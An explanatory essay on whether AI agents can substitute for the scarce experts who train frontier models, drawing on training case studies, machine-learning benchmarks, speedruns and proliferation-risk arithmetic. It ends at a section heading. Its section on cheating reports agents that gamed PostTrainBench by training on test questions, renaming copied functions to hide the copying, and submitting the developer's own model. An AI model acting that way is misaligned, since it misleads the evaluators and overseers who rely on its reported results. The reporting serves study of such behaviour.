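# Can AI agents replace the scarce expertise needed to train frontier AI models?

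## What it takes to train a frontier model, and how AI might supply the skill

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best level of its day, and the companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are called frontier labs. Training a frontier model takes chips, data and experts, who are scarce. This scarcity limits who can build advanced AI, a limit usually called the talent barrier. Much of the experts' work is machine learning engineering, the practical side of building and training models: preparing data, writing training code, running and debugging jobs, tuning settings and measuring results. Language models now do parts of this work as agents, which repeatedly run a command, read the result and decide the next step. If agents could do enough of it, a group with chips and data but few experts might train models that only frontier labs can train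 today. Whether agents can lower the talent barrier depends on what the experts do, which outsiders seldom see.

### From plan to release

Frontier labs publish little about how their training runs went, but two teams outside them have published a great deal. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the team made SmolLM3, a small language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters.

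A team first has to decide whether to train a model at all. Hugging Face describes teams that get a hundred chips for three months, pick a model size arbitrarily, and half a year later have a model that nobody uses. Once the purpose is clear, the team chooses an architecture, the layout of the network, and rarely designs one from scratch. Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, uses the design of DeepSeek-V3, and the first Qwen models used that of Meta's Llama. A borrowed design includes years of other people's debugging, which a team designing its own would have to repeat.

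The next step is preparing the data, which teams count in tokens (words or pieces of words). People pick sources, filter them and set the proportions, and plausible guesses often fail. For example, adding academic papers seems sensible but can make a small model worse, because their style is narrow and models learn best from varied prose. Hugging Face followed published advice to make code a quarter of the mix, saw scores on English tests fall, and cut the share to 10%. In earlier projects, it had found that careful manual trials set the proportions at least as well as automatic methods.

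Pre-training, the first training on a very large body of data, uses most of the compute (chip time), so teams settle the main choices beforehand on small models. The K2 Team trained small models at many learning rates, the learning rate being the size of each adjustment to the parameters. The best rate η fell roughly with the square root of the number of parameters in use, N:

η ∝ 1/√N

A model a hundred times larger therefore needs about a tenth of the learning rate. Other trials gave less clear results. The team had planned to feed the flagship 67 million tokens between adjustments, close to DeepSeek's figure, and tested that choice on models of three small sizes. Halving the amount cut the training loss (the measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) by 3 to 5%. On text held back from training, the improvement was 1.1% at one size and 0.4% at another, while the result at the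 third was slightly worse. The team still chose to halve the amount for a run of 15 trillion tokens, and I think it took judgment to decide that the evidence was sufficient.

Some faults appear only in a full-length training run. When Hugging Face launched a run on 384 chips, the training speed collapsed within hours. Overloaded storage caused part of the slowdown. The rest came from a data-loading program that built one index for the whole run. The index grew with the number of planned steps, so the short trial runs had never shown the problem.

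Long runs also suffer loss spikes, sudden jumps in a loss that should fall smoothly. The K2 Team wrote a monitor that checks the loss every 30 minutes and, after a bad spike, restarts training from the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). That was usually enough, but in 40 cases the flagship run had to go back further. At one point the software resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback to an earlier one let training continue. The team deliberately doesn't guard against this loop, because repeated failure at one step is the signal for an engineer to decide how far to rewind.

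That engineer has no settled theory of what causes loss spikes. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that Google's PaLM team met roughly 20 spikes and each time went back about 100 steps and skipped the data that had set off the spike, while the team behind Meta's OPT lowered the learning rate. But when the PaLM team replayed the same data from other checkpoints, it got no spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites this result as evidence that bad data alone cannot be the cause.

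Post-training, the later training that makes the model useful, brings its own problems. The K2 Team trained separate versions of its flagship for five kinds of task, merged them, and then tuned the merged model on demonstrations. When the team applied its mathematics recipe to the smallest model, the model's outputs became much less varied, and the team had to alternate mathematics with coding. At Hugging Face, people chatting with unfinished versions of SmolLM3 found that their own code had deleted every system message (the standing instructions to an assistant) from the training data.

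Evaluation runs alongside all of this. People choose the tests, keep test questions out of the training data and compare each checkpoint with earlier models. Inexperienced teams tend to put off preparing their tests, and Hugging Face admits that it too began training before many of its tests were ready.

### How a shared random seed cost a trillion tokens

Hugging Face repaired its data loading and relaunched the SmolLM3 run, which looked healthy for two days, with steady speed, falling loss and rising test scores. At about 1 trillion tokens, the team compared those scores with those of its older model, SmolLM2, at the same point in training. SmolLM3 scored lower, even though it had nearly twice the parameters and a better data mix.

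Trial runs had already ruled out almost every change between the two models as the cause. One remaining possibility was tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across several chips. SmolLM2 had fitted on a single chip and had never needed it. So the engineers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the new set-up twice, once with the split and once without, and the split version had the higher loss. They then found the reason in the code. Every chip in a group used the same random seed to generate its starting weights, so the pieces of each layer began training correlated when they should have been independent. The engineers fixed this with two lines of code that add each chip's number to the seed.

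The team found the bug within a day of noticing the gap, discarded about an eleventh of the planned training and started over. Those two lines were easy to write, but Hugging Face knew to look for a problem only because it had trained a similar model before and kept the checkpoints. The loss was falling and scores were rising, so a newcomer would probably have let the run finish and ended up with a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost. Newcomers can now draw on some of this experience, since the K2 Team has released 380 checkpoints along with its training logs.

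### Execution, tacit knowledge and research taste

Execution means carrying out an already specified plan, such as writing the data loader, launching the job, or running the comparison with and without tensor parallelism. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on automated AI research, assumes without trying to prove it that much of the work at frontier labs reduces to this sort of software engineering. That is a reasonable description of making the two-line repair, but a poor description of forming the suspicion that led to it.

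Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. When SmolLM3's loss curve looked noisier than it should, the engineers remembered a shuffling bug from years earlier and knew where to look. OpenAI's staff described something similar in a podcast about training GPT-4.5, a very large model. In the extracts Glenn Lockwood annotated in *GPT-4.5*, they estimate that a run that looks really bad turns out to be fine about half the time. *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's machine-made notes on the podcast, reports that they compared interpreting noisy signals to "reading tea leaves".

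Their best debugging story, though, suggests that some of what passes for tacit knowledge may be patience. The run crashed once every hundred or thousand steps, and the team investigated even though crashes that rare could have been ignored. Staff voted on the likely cause, and according to Deciphr AI's notes, the true one got the fewest votes. It was a fault in the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the standard software library for machine learning. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, says the fault silently produced wrong results. Somebody found it by reading through rarely used code, which an agent can do for as long as someone pays for the chip time.

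Research taste is judgement about which ideas and experiments deserve effort. It matters most when compute is short, as Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) illustrates with invented numbers. Suppose a lab has enough chips to run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets a useful insight from two of them, and an outstanding researcher from three. Hiring more very good researchers barely helps, because they end up with the same two insights.

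These skills differ in how easily an agent could learn them. Code either runs or fails, so an agent can get plenty of quick feedback by executing it. Tacit knowledge is written down less often, although reports like the K2 Team's are adding to the written record. Testing a choice of research direction may take months and a great deal of compute, so there are few results to learn from.

### Why chips and data are not enough

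Skill is a separate input from compute and data. With twice as many chips, SmolLM3's seed bug would have done the same damage sooner, and more data would not have exposed it. Skill can substitute for compute to some extent, though. Epoch AI notes that some researchers may be able to change many things at once in a training run on intuition, while most people would use compute to test each change separately.

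Frontier labs pay heavily for skilled researchers. In May 2026 Epoch AI put annual pay at around $1 million for most researchers at these labs and above $30 million for the most sought-after, compared with about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, published around August 2025, mentions reports that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes labs repeatedly hiring from one small pool, and even well-funded start-ups losing their founders to larger rivals.

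However, a researcher paid thirty times the usual salary need not be thirty times as good, so pay is a bad measure of how much skill an agent would have to supply. Epoch AI argues that a small advantage in ability earns far higher pay when one person's work reaches a billion users and two good people can't replace one slightly better person. Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments, and many manage teams.

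### Two ways the barrier could fall

Agents might let each expert do more. A training run that once needed two hundred engineers might need twenty, each directing many agents and stepping in when something looks wrong. Every group would still need its own experts, so the number of experts in the world would still limit the number of groups.

Agents might also replace the expertise, so that people who have never trained a large model could do so. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) includes this case in one of its warning thresholds, part of which is that agents can reach catastrophic capabilities with no more human help than "a handful of people with generic technical skills" could give. The number of experts would then no longer be a limit, and the main limits would be compute and money.

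Multiplication and replacement would probably have opposite effects on pay. Epoch AI expects top researchers to earn more as research turns into managing agents, which fits multiplication. Some researchers in Axios's account fear they will lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of the work, which fits replacement. The two also require different evidence. If experienced engineers finish sooner with an agent, that supports multiplication but doesn't show whether a novice could finish at all.

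### A fixed level and parity

Whether a small team could train a sufficiently capable model depends on the target. One target is a fixed level of capability that frontier labs reached at some earlier date, such as GPT-4's in March 2023. The other is parity, which means matching what frontier labs can do at the same date.

Training a new frontier model can take far more people than retraining an older one, as OpenAI's experience shows. According to Deciphr AI's notes, the team said that GPT-4.5 took "hundreds of people" and almost all of the company's effort. Weights & Biases reports that the system built for that run could retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people. GPT-4.5 also brought problems that GPT-4 had not. For example, no single cluster had enough compute for it, so OpenAI had to learn to train across several.

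Weights & Biases credits the saving to better joint design of the model and its infrastructure, and does not mention agents. More generally, the number of people needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls anyway as designs, data and debugged software spread, so a small team that reaches GPT-4's level with an agent's help has not shown that the agent made the difference. Its success is even weaker evidence that it could match the frontier labs, which also have agents, often better ones, and more compute to run them on.

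A team can also fail to reach parity with the leaders and still reach a fixed level of capability. If it always stays two years behind, it still reaches every level they do, two years later. If the leaders pause, their level stops rising, so parity is itself a fixed level until they resume.

### Why more builders could mean more risk

A model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, whether or not a better model exists elsewhere. In its 2025 safety policy, which Clymer and colleagues quote, Google DeepMind warns that the misuse of models that speed up AI progress could lead to "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". Clymer and colleagues add that attackers who stole a lab's AI software could use it to build stronger systems without first assembling a skilled workforce.

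A little arithmetic shows why the number of builders matters. Let n groups each run an independent chance p of a first catastrophic mistake. The chance that at least one of them makes it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total risk is about 8% with four groups and about 33% with twenty. If the four leaders stop, the risk falls to zero when they are the only groups, but only to about 28% when there are sixteen others. Restraint by a few leaders achieves much less when many others can carry on, and agreement among twenty groups is harder to reach than agreement among four.

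The formula leaves out correlated mistakes and differences between groups. Groups that all rely on the same agent may share its blind spots, so their mistakes would not be independent. With p unchanged, this would lower the chance of at least one mistake. Inexperienced groups might also have a higher p than the leaders. Clymer and colleagues also concede that proliferation may strengthen defences against misuse, spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. They are unsure whether, in general, these benefits outweigh the risks. For systems that could quickly improve enough to cause extreme catastrophes, they advise caution until society has shown that it can withstand an attack.

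### Is the know-how already widespread?

This assumes that a lack of skill is what now keeps people from training frontier models. If the know-how has already spread, the obstacle is the cost of compute, and agents change little.

Hugging Face suggests that the skill needed to train large models has spread. It estimates that two or three people, given enough compute, could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, Meta's leading model in 2024. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports that one researcher, working from an open recipe on a single server, reproduced the core stages of post-training within weeks. Others can usually copy a published technique with far less effort than it took to discover.

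Others think only a few people matter. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a non-profit, told Transformer that the top researchers behind the biggest innovations might number only in the "double digits". Gulf Times reported that labs commonly believe a very small number of individuals can determine whether a model succeeds, and quoted a 2023 post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised "10,000x" researchers. Altman has reason to say this because he competes for recruits, and Epoch AI's argument about pay suggests discounting it. Davidson's estimate is harder to dismiss, but it is one person's informed guess.

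Much of the disagreement comes from counting different people. Davidson counts those who advance the frontier, while Hugging Face counts those who can reproduce a published result, and both could be right. They disagree about the cases in between, such as reproducing last year's best closed model, whose makers never published the recipe. A team trying to do that needs either the experimental results that researchers remember or the compute to run the experiments again. Those results do leak, since the labs keep hiring one another's staff.

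A further weakness in the evidence that the know-how is widespread is that neither Hugging Face's estimate nor Pluralis' report describes what happens when a capable programmer who has never trained a language model takes on the job. Hugging Face calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline", and its own team had trained several models before SmolLM3. The two or three people in its estimate presumably have similar experience.

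## Benchmarks that set machine learning tasks and score them automatically

A benchmark comes closer than either of those reports to showing what agents can do without an expert. An agent gets a machine learning task, a computer and a deadline, and a program scores what it submits. Since no person helps, a good score is evidence that agents could replace expertise and not only make experts more productive, at least on tasks small enough to fit into a test.

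### How an engineering agent works

An engineering agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a search procedure. The scaffold runs each command the model writes and adds the output to the history the model reads next. Most agents start by writing a simple but complete solution and running it. If it crashes, they read the error message and debug. If it runs, they read the score, change something and run it again. They keep the best version and submit it when time runs out.

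Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) published the log of one such run in *PostTrainBench*. They gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The agent had to post-train a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, to do better on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Before training the model, the agent tried it on 20 problems, and the model solved none. The agent then searched the web for programming examples and wrote a training script, with a filter to discard any example containing one of about 70 function names from the test. It launched training on 203,178 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, the job hit a time limit with 38% of the work done.

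With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and started again. This time training finished, but the evaluation script crashed. The agent worked out from the error that Gemma 3 also handles images and needed a configuration file that was missing from the trained copy. It downloaded the file and measured a score of 28.7%. In the last 48 minutes it trained on 30,000 examples, reached 37.3% and submitted the result. The run took 104 turns and cost $4.62 in model fees.

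The agent debugged well but planned badly. At the speed shown in the log, the first job needed almost 15 hours, but the budget was ten hours. An engineer who timed the first few hundred steps would have known this within about ten minutes.

### Searching over many candidates

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) treats an agent as a search policy that picks which of the agent's working solutions to change next, plus a set of operators that make the changes.

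The simplest policy is greedy: always work on the best solution so far. An agent called Autoresearch does this, and keeps a change to the code only if the score on validation data (data held back from training) strictly improves. Greedy search can get stuck on a solution that is good but has no room left to improve. Tree search keeps the older candidates and can return to them. One common rule, UCT, rates each candidate by

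Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average score of the solutions built from that candidate, n is the number of times the agent has worked on it, N is the total number of attempts, and c sets how strongly the rule favours neglected candidates. Suppose candidate A averages 0.80 after nine attempts, candidate B scores 0.76 after one, and c is 0.1. A's rating is then 0.85 and B's is 0.91, so the agent goes back to B, while a greedy agent would have carried on with A. Evolutionary search keeps a whole population of solutions, makes new ones by altering or combining the better ones, and drops the worst.

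Toledo and colleagues found that the policy and the operators have to suit each other. Their best pairing raised an agent's success rate on the easier part of MLE-bench, a benchmark described below, from 39.6% to 47.7%. But more complicated search does not always improve results. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents and found that greedy Autoresearch did as well overall as an agent with tree search, and both did much better than the other four. A greedy loop takes little skill to build, so a small team would probably lose little by starting with one.

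### MLE-bench: medals in old Kaggle competitions

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. *MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past competitions into tasks for agents, such as detecting whale calls, predicting taxi fares and spotting melanoma. The recommended set-up gives the agent 24 hours on a machine with one mid-range chip. The main measure is the share of competitions in which the agent's score would have won a medal. Kaggle awards medals by rank. In a competition with a thousand or more teams, the top 10% get at least a bronze, and in one with fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% do.

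The comparison with people is rough. Kaggle doesn't release its hidden test data, so Chan and colleagues split the public training data into new training and test sets. An agent therefore trains on less data than the original entrants had, and its rank is based on a different test set. It also has newer tools, such as pretrained models that entrants in the 2013 whale competition could not download.

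In October 2024 the best agent, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of the competitions according to the original paper, or 17.1% according to the public leaderboard. In February 2026 an entry called Disarray won medals in 77.78%. Disarray combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so its score can't be attributed to any one model. Its code is not public.

Disarray is also marked for known leakage, meaning that the agent used test answers that the task files give away by mistake. The second-placed entry, at 62.66%, has the same mark. The best unmarked entries, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, both reached 61.33%, relying mainly on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Chan and colleagues list four competitions with such leaks. Removing Disarray's medals in all four would lower its score by 5.3 percentage points to about 72%, so the known leaks can't explain its lead. However, developers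 report leakage themselves, and an unmarked agent may have used leaked answers without its developers noticing. As of April 2026, the leaderboard had no entry later than 14 February.

Better models and better scaffolds both contributed to the rise. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o won medals in 1.6%, 4.9% or 8.6% of competitions, depending on which of three scaffolds it ran in. *MARS* (2026) held the scaffold fixed and replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the medal rate on the hardest competitions from 20.0% to 31.1%.

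These results show that agents can now do much of what a good Kaggle entrant does. But a shortage of Kaggle skill was never what kept people from training frontier models. Kaggle datasets are mostly tidy, the models are small, and thousands of amateurs have learned to compete.

### Agents and experts on the same clock

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues published in 2024, used tasks closer to a lab's own work. The benchmark, from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has seven environments. Each is a small research engineering problem, such as making a program for an AI chip run faster. To set a human standard, 61 experts made a total of 71 eight-hour attempts.

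With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents tried many things quickly but gained less from extra time. The agents of 2024 are long obsolete, and the point where experts overtake agents has very likely moved, but the result is still a reason not to compare agents and people at a single budget. The expenditure horizon measures the crossover point as the budget above which spending on human experts buys more improvement than spending on an agent.

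METR later switched to measuring how long a task an agent can finish. It times skilled people on many tasks, runs the agent on the same ones, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with horizons doubling every 89 days since 2024. A correction to METR's method in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.

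In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Even a reliable measurement would be weak evidence of whether an agent could handle a training run, which lasts weeks. The tasks are mostly software work with a clear test of success, and a 50% success rate is far too low for a job that a team can afford to do only once.

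### PostTrainBench: can an agent do a lab's post-training?

The Gemma run described above is from one of 28 combinations in PostTrainBench, which pairs four small base models (models straight from pre-training) with seven tests. The tests cover mathematics, science, coding, calling software functions, creative writing and health advice. For each pair, the agent gets ten hours on one H100 and access to the internet, but no starter code or data. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Another language model inspects each run, and if it finds cheating, the run receives the base model's score.

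The overall figure is a weighted average, in which each test i has a weight proportional to

1 / (official score on i − untrained score on i)

The official score is for the version of the model that its makers post-trained. Tests on which their post-training raised the score only a little therefore count for more.

In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, which is 36% of the way from the untrained models' 7.5% to the 51.1% scored by the makers' own versions. This probably overstates the agent's skill, because base models often give the right answer in the wrong format, and an agent can fix that with a short, standard training run. When Rank and colleagues left the base models untrained and put a few worked examples in the prompt, the average rose to 18.1%. They therefore expected scores up to about 30% to come fairly easily, but thought that going much higher would take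 harder methods, such as reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good answers) or learning from a stronger model's outputs.

The agents rarely tried more difficult methods. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and only some of Anthropic's models added reinforcement learning as a second stage. Many agents also stopped early, some after two or three hours. The gains varied widely between tasks. Opus 4.6 raised the average score on function calling from 1.5% to 75.9%, but it reached 5.0% on competition mathematics, where the official models scored 29.2%.

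In three cases, a model trained by an agent scored higher than the version its developer released. The agent-trained Gemma-3-4B scored 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's version, and 33% on a science test, against 31%. The agent-trained SmolLM3 scored 91% on function calling, against 84% for Hugging Face's version. The agents had far less compute than the developers, but they also had a much easier goal. They trained for one test and could let the model's other abilities get worse, while Google and Hugging Face wanted models that could chat, reason and write in several languages. These results show that an agent can specialise a model with relatively little compute, which is useful, but specialising a model is a small part of a post-training team's work.

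### Cheating on the test

Some agents raised their scores without doing what the scores were meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. In one round of audits, Rank and colleagues recorded 23 violations by five agents. Several agents loaded the test questions and trained on them. Opus 4.6, the agent with the highest score, also had the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. It copied test problems into its training script as if they were new examples, and once added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, repeatedly failed to train a model and then submitted the version made by the model's developers instead.

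Some cases may have been honest mistakes. The function-calling dataset has a part labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. The same agent produced the 89% score on function calling. Since a flagged run gets the score the model had before the agent trained it, the 89% run was presumably not flagged. But Rank and colleagues say their automatic judge can miss violations, and I would want to see that result repeated before relying on it much.

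The scaffold affects how often agents cheat. *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same model, Kimi K3, in several scaffolds. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, 8.2% of submissions broke the rules, compared with 32.9% in OpenAI's Codex. Restricting the agents to a fixed set of permitted operations lowered the rates to 4.7% and 10.5%. The paper's own system, which adds separate agents to review the experiments, had no recorded violations.

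### Higher scores since March

Two third-party trackers list higher scores on PostTrainBench. LLM Stats' *PostTrainBench* gives 37.1% for MiniMax M3, and AnotherWrapper's *Posttrain Bench* (2026) gives 36.6% for Kimi K3. Each tracker lists only one model's score, so neither compares models under equal conditions. If the figures are right, the best agents now close about two thirds of the gap to the makers' versions, up from about a third in March.

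Du and colleagues report an even narrower gap, but only for one base model, Qwen3-4B. Their system brought the model to an average score of 54.49, compared with 66.47 for the makers' version. These scores are not comparable with the 23.2%, because they are plain averages and the untrained model scored 28.06. The system closed 69% of the gap between the untrained model and the makers' version, while the same agent model in plain Claude Code closed 41%.

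### Handing over expertise as text

If agents lack the habits of experienced engineers, one remedy is to write those habits down. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does this for PostTrainBench, with written workflows for data preparation, training, evaluation, and planning with a log. The agent must look at how the test presents its questions before formatting any training data, do a small trial run before a large one, and use one fixed training program. After each evaluation, it reads 15 random answers and decides whether the failures come from the data, the training or the prompt format. It then records what it did and what to try next.

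Any careful engineer already does all of this. Checking the formatted data, for example, would help catch a fault like the deleted system messages in SmolLM3's training data. The workflows still raised the PostTrainBench score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper Chinese model, from 12.13 to 19.58. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improved less, from 23.21 to 26.94. Its gain of 3.7 points is not much larger than the 2.4-point spread that Rank and colleagues measured between repeated runs of the same model.

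Yu and colleagues also removed the workflows one at a time, using GPT-5.4 on one of the base models:

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Agent with no workflows | 26.7 |
| All workflows | 32.6 |
| Without data preparation | 29.1 |
| Without planning and log | 24.1 |
| Without evaluation | 24.0 |
| Without training | 20.2 |

In three of the four cases, an agent with part of the guidance did worse than an agent with none. The workflows seem to depend on one another. For example, without the training instructions, the agent was less consistent about where it saved its models, and more of its later evaluation commands failed.

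A second experiment found a larger benefit. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) gave an agent a library of training recipes and known pitfalls, a journal of its own experiments, and a second agent to diagnose each trained model. With this support, the agent closed 75.1% of the gap to the makers' version on three tests, compared with 48.6% when working alone. Only the library contains human expertise, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from it rather than from better record-keeping.

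However, when Du and colleagues ran AutoTrainess with Kimi K3, it scored 30.75, far below the 43.68 that the same model scored in plain Claude Code. AutoTrainess competes with their own system, and they may not have set it up as well as its makers would. Another possible explanation is that rules written to make a weaker model more reliable hold back a stronger one, for instance by forbidding it to change its training program.

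Lessons from other agents can fail to transfer too. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, had models write down what they learned from one task and then attempt another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average rose by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because its lessons were to check its work and undo bad changes. Opus 4.7's average barely changed, and on one task it spent six rounds applying a trick from the earlier task that only slowed the new program. When two models received each other's lessons, they either did no better or lost the gains they had made with their own.

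So written guides can pass some know-how to agents, especially routine checks, and especially to weaker models. This matters for small teams because one expert can write a guide that anyone can copy. But the guides tested so far cover tasks that take hours on one chip and that many people have already described in public. These tests don't show that the skills frontier labs keep private could be passed on the same way.

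### Newer and harder suites

Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026), last updated in October, sets four tasks with budgets of 12 to 30 hours. Each task has a reference result for comparison.

| Task | Starting point | Reference | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 MB of Wikipedia (bits per byte, lower is better) | 2.92 | 1.2435 | 1.2505 |
| Train a small language model (bits per byte, lower is better) | 1.3699 | 0.85 | 0.8232 |
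| Improve an automatic judge of web apps (agreement with people) | 50% | 93.6% | 81.46% |
| Post-train a model to answer financial questions (accuracy) | 35.38% | 59.42% | 44.53% |

An agent beat the reference only in training a small language model. The winner, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, wrote a program that trains the model in 30 minutes on one H100, and the whole task cost $294. The reference, a research result published in 2019, took 175 hours on an older chip. Vals AI cautions that the two set-ups don't match exactly, but the result still fits the idea that agents reach a fixed level of human performance some years after people do. The best programs combined techniques that others had already published, many of them after 2019, so the win is little evidence that agents now match human researchers.

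The agents did much worse at post-training. They had sixteen chips, 30 hours, and $100 to spend on calls to other models, and 18 of the 27 entries were less accurate than the original model. Claude Opus 5 did well because it noticed that the model being trained left out a required piece of information in about 84% of its early document searches, and generated examples that taught the model to include it. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two versions but judged neither to be better than the original, so it submitted the original with better instructions and came fourth.

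Running more experiments did not reliably improve results. On the language-model task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran 114 trials and finished behind most of its rivals, while Fable 5.1 ran 47 and finished fourth. Vals AI concludes that agents are good at running experiments and catching misleading measurements, but lack the judgment to find the most promising directions and commit to them. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between models mean little.

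Li and colleagues reached a similar view after 756 runs, in which seven models each attempted 36 tasks three times. Every model scored between 0.88 and 0.97 on execution, meaning whether the agent turned an idea into something that ran correctly. The models scored only 0.47 to 0.61 on how quickly they found good directions. The two scales differ, so the scores can't be compared precisely, but the gap fits the earlier distinction between execution and research taste. Li and colleagues also judged that only three of the 252 best solutions used a new approach. Open-ended tests such as InnovationEval examine the ability to find new approaches more directly.

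The models differed more in reliability than in peak ability. The gap between the best and worst model was 0.237 on the average of three runs but only 0.122 on the best of three. A team that runs a weaker agent several times and keeps the best result could therefore recover part of the difference, if it can tell which result is best.

### Large clusters, unclear goals and costly mistakes

Most of these tasks run on a single chip, and the largest, Vals AI's post-training task, uses sixteen. Many of the faults of large runs, such as SmolLM3's seed bug, can't occur on a single chip. Agents in Li and colleagues' study were also weakest at low-level chip programming, which large runs depend on. A benchmark with hundreds of chips would be expensive to run even once, and few testers could afford to compare 27 models on it.

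The tasks also have preset goals, whereas real teams must decide what the model is for and which measurements to trust. An agent that has to make part of that choice itself can go badly wrong. In the financial task, agents saw only 27 sample questions and had to devise most of their own checks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose its final model by whether the model completed simulated tool calls, and accuracy on the real questions fell from 35.38% to 3.54%.

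Mistakes in these tests are cheap. Rank and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour, so the Gemma training job that timed out wasted about $15 of chip time. Hugging Face lost roughly two days on 384 chips to the seed bug, which would come to about $50,000 at the same price. An agent that improves by trial and error can afford many $15 failures, but if each failure cost $50,000, it would have to recognise most bad runs before starting them. The agent in the Gemma example failed to do this even though it required only a simple estimate of training time.

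## Speedruns that compare agents with human experts by cost

A speedrun is a public contest to train a small model to a set quality as fast as possible. The chips and data also stay fixed, and each entrant starts from the fastest program so far and tries to beat it. The organisers publish every record with its code, so a tester can start an agent from an old record and compare its progress with what people achieved from the same point. Few other benchmark tasks have had years of expert work, so a good score on one may only mean that easy improvements were still available.

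### A small version of pre-training

In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model from 2019. They use eight H100 chips and try to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as quickly as possible. They may change the architecture, the settings, the low-level chip code and almost anything else. The first program, in May 2024, took about 45 minutes. By March 2026, METR had counted 77 records from 36 contributors, and the record time had fallen to 1.43 minutes.

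The work is close to real pre-training research, and one of its products, Muon, has already been used in large models. Muon is an optimizer, a rule for turning a model's errors into adjustments to its parameters. It appeared in the speedrun in October 2024 and cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) notes that Kimi K2, a 1-trillion-parameter model, has since used Muon, and that PyTorch now includes it.

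The speedrun's scale is unrealistic, though. Kimi K2 has about 8,000 times as many parameters as the speedrun's model. A full training run costs about 50 cents at the chip prices Rank and colleagues give, and it ends long before a fault like SmolLM3's overloaded storage could appear. Some tricks that save time at this size may also do nothing for a large model. METR cites research in which the biggest efficiency gains came from techniques that help more as scale grows, and a contest at one small size gives entrants no reason to look for such techniques.

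### Shallow changes and new ideas

METR also sorted the records by how hard each idea was to think of. A shallow change might be upgrading a software library or lowering one setting from 30 to 15. A moderate change adapts a known method in a way that takes expertise. A deep change is a new idea, or one from another field that few people would have thought to use. A breakthrough is new research that others adopt widely, such as Muon.

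Shallow changes can still produce large speed-ups. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speed-up of 31 times. Because speed-ups multiply, deeper changes contributed a factor of only about 1.5. Techniques copied from papers and libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6 times.

Copying was also much cheaper than inventing. METR estimates that a 1% improvement cost about $200 of labour until around record 19, while entrants were mostly bringing in known techniques, and about $2,500 after that, when they had to invent more of their own. This favours a small team that aims for a fixed level of capability, because it can copy what others have published. A team that wants to match the leaders has to pay something like the higher price, unless an agent can do the inventing.

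By April 2026, the speedrun's official history credited an AI agent alongside a person in four records. METR rated the ideas behind all four as shallow or moderate. In one, the agent replaced slow loops with faster library calls, which saved about 1.2%. Another agent, Station, found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, since a random handful of recent human records would look much the same. The four records don't show the failed attempts, the cost of running the agents or how much their human partners steered them.

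### The expenditure horizon

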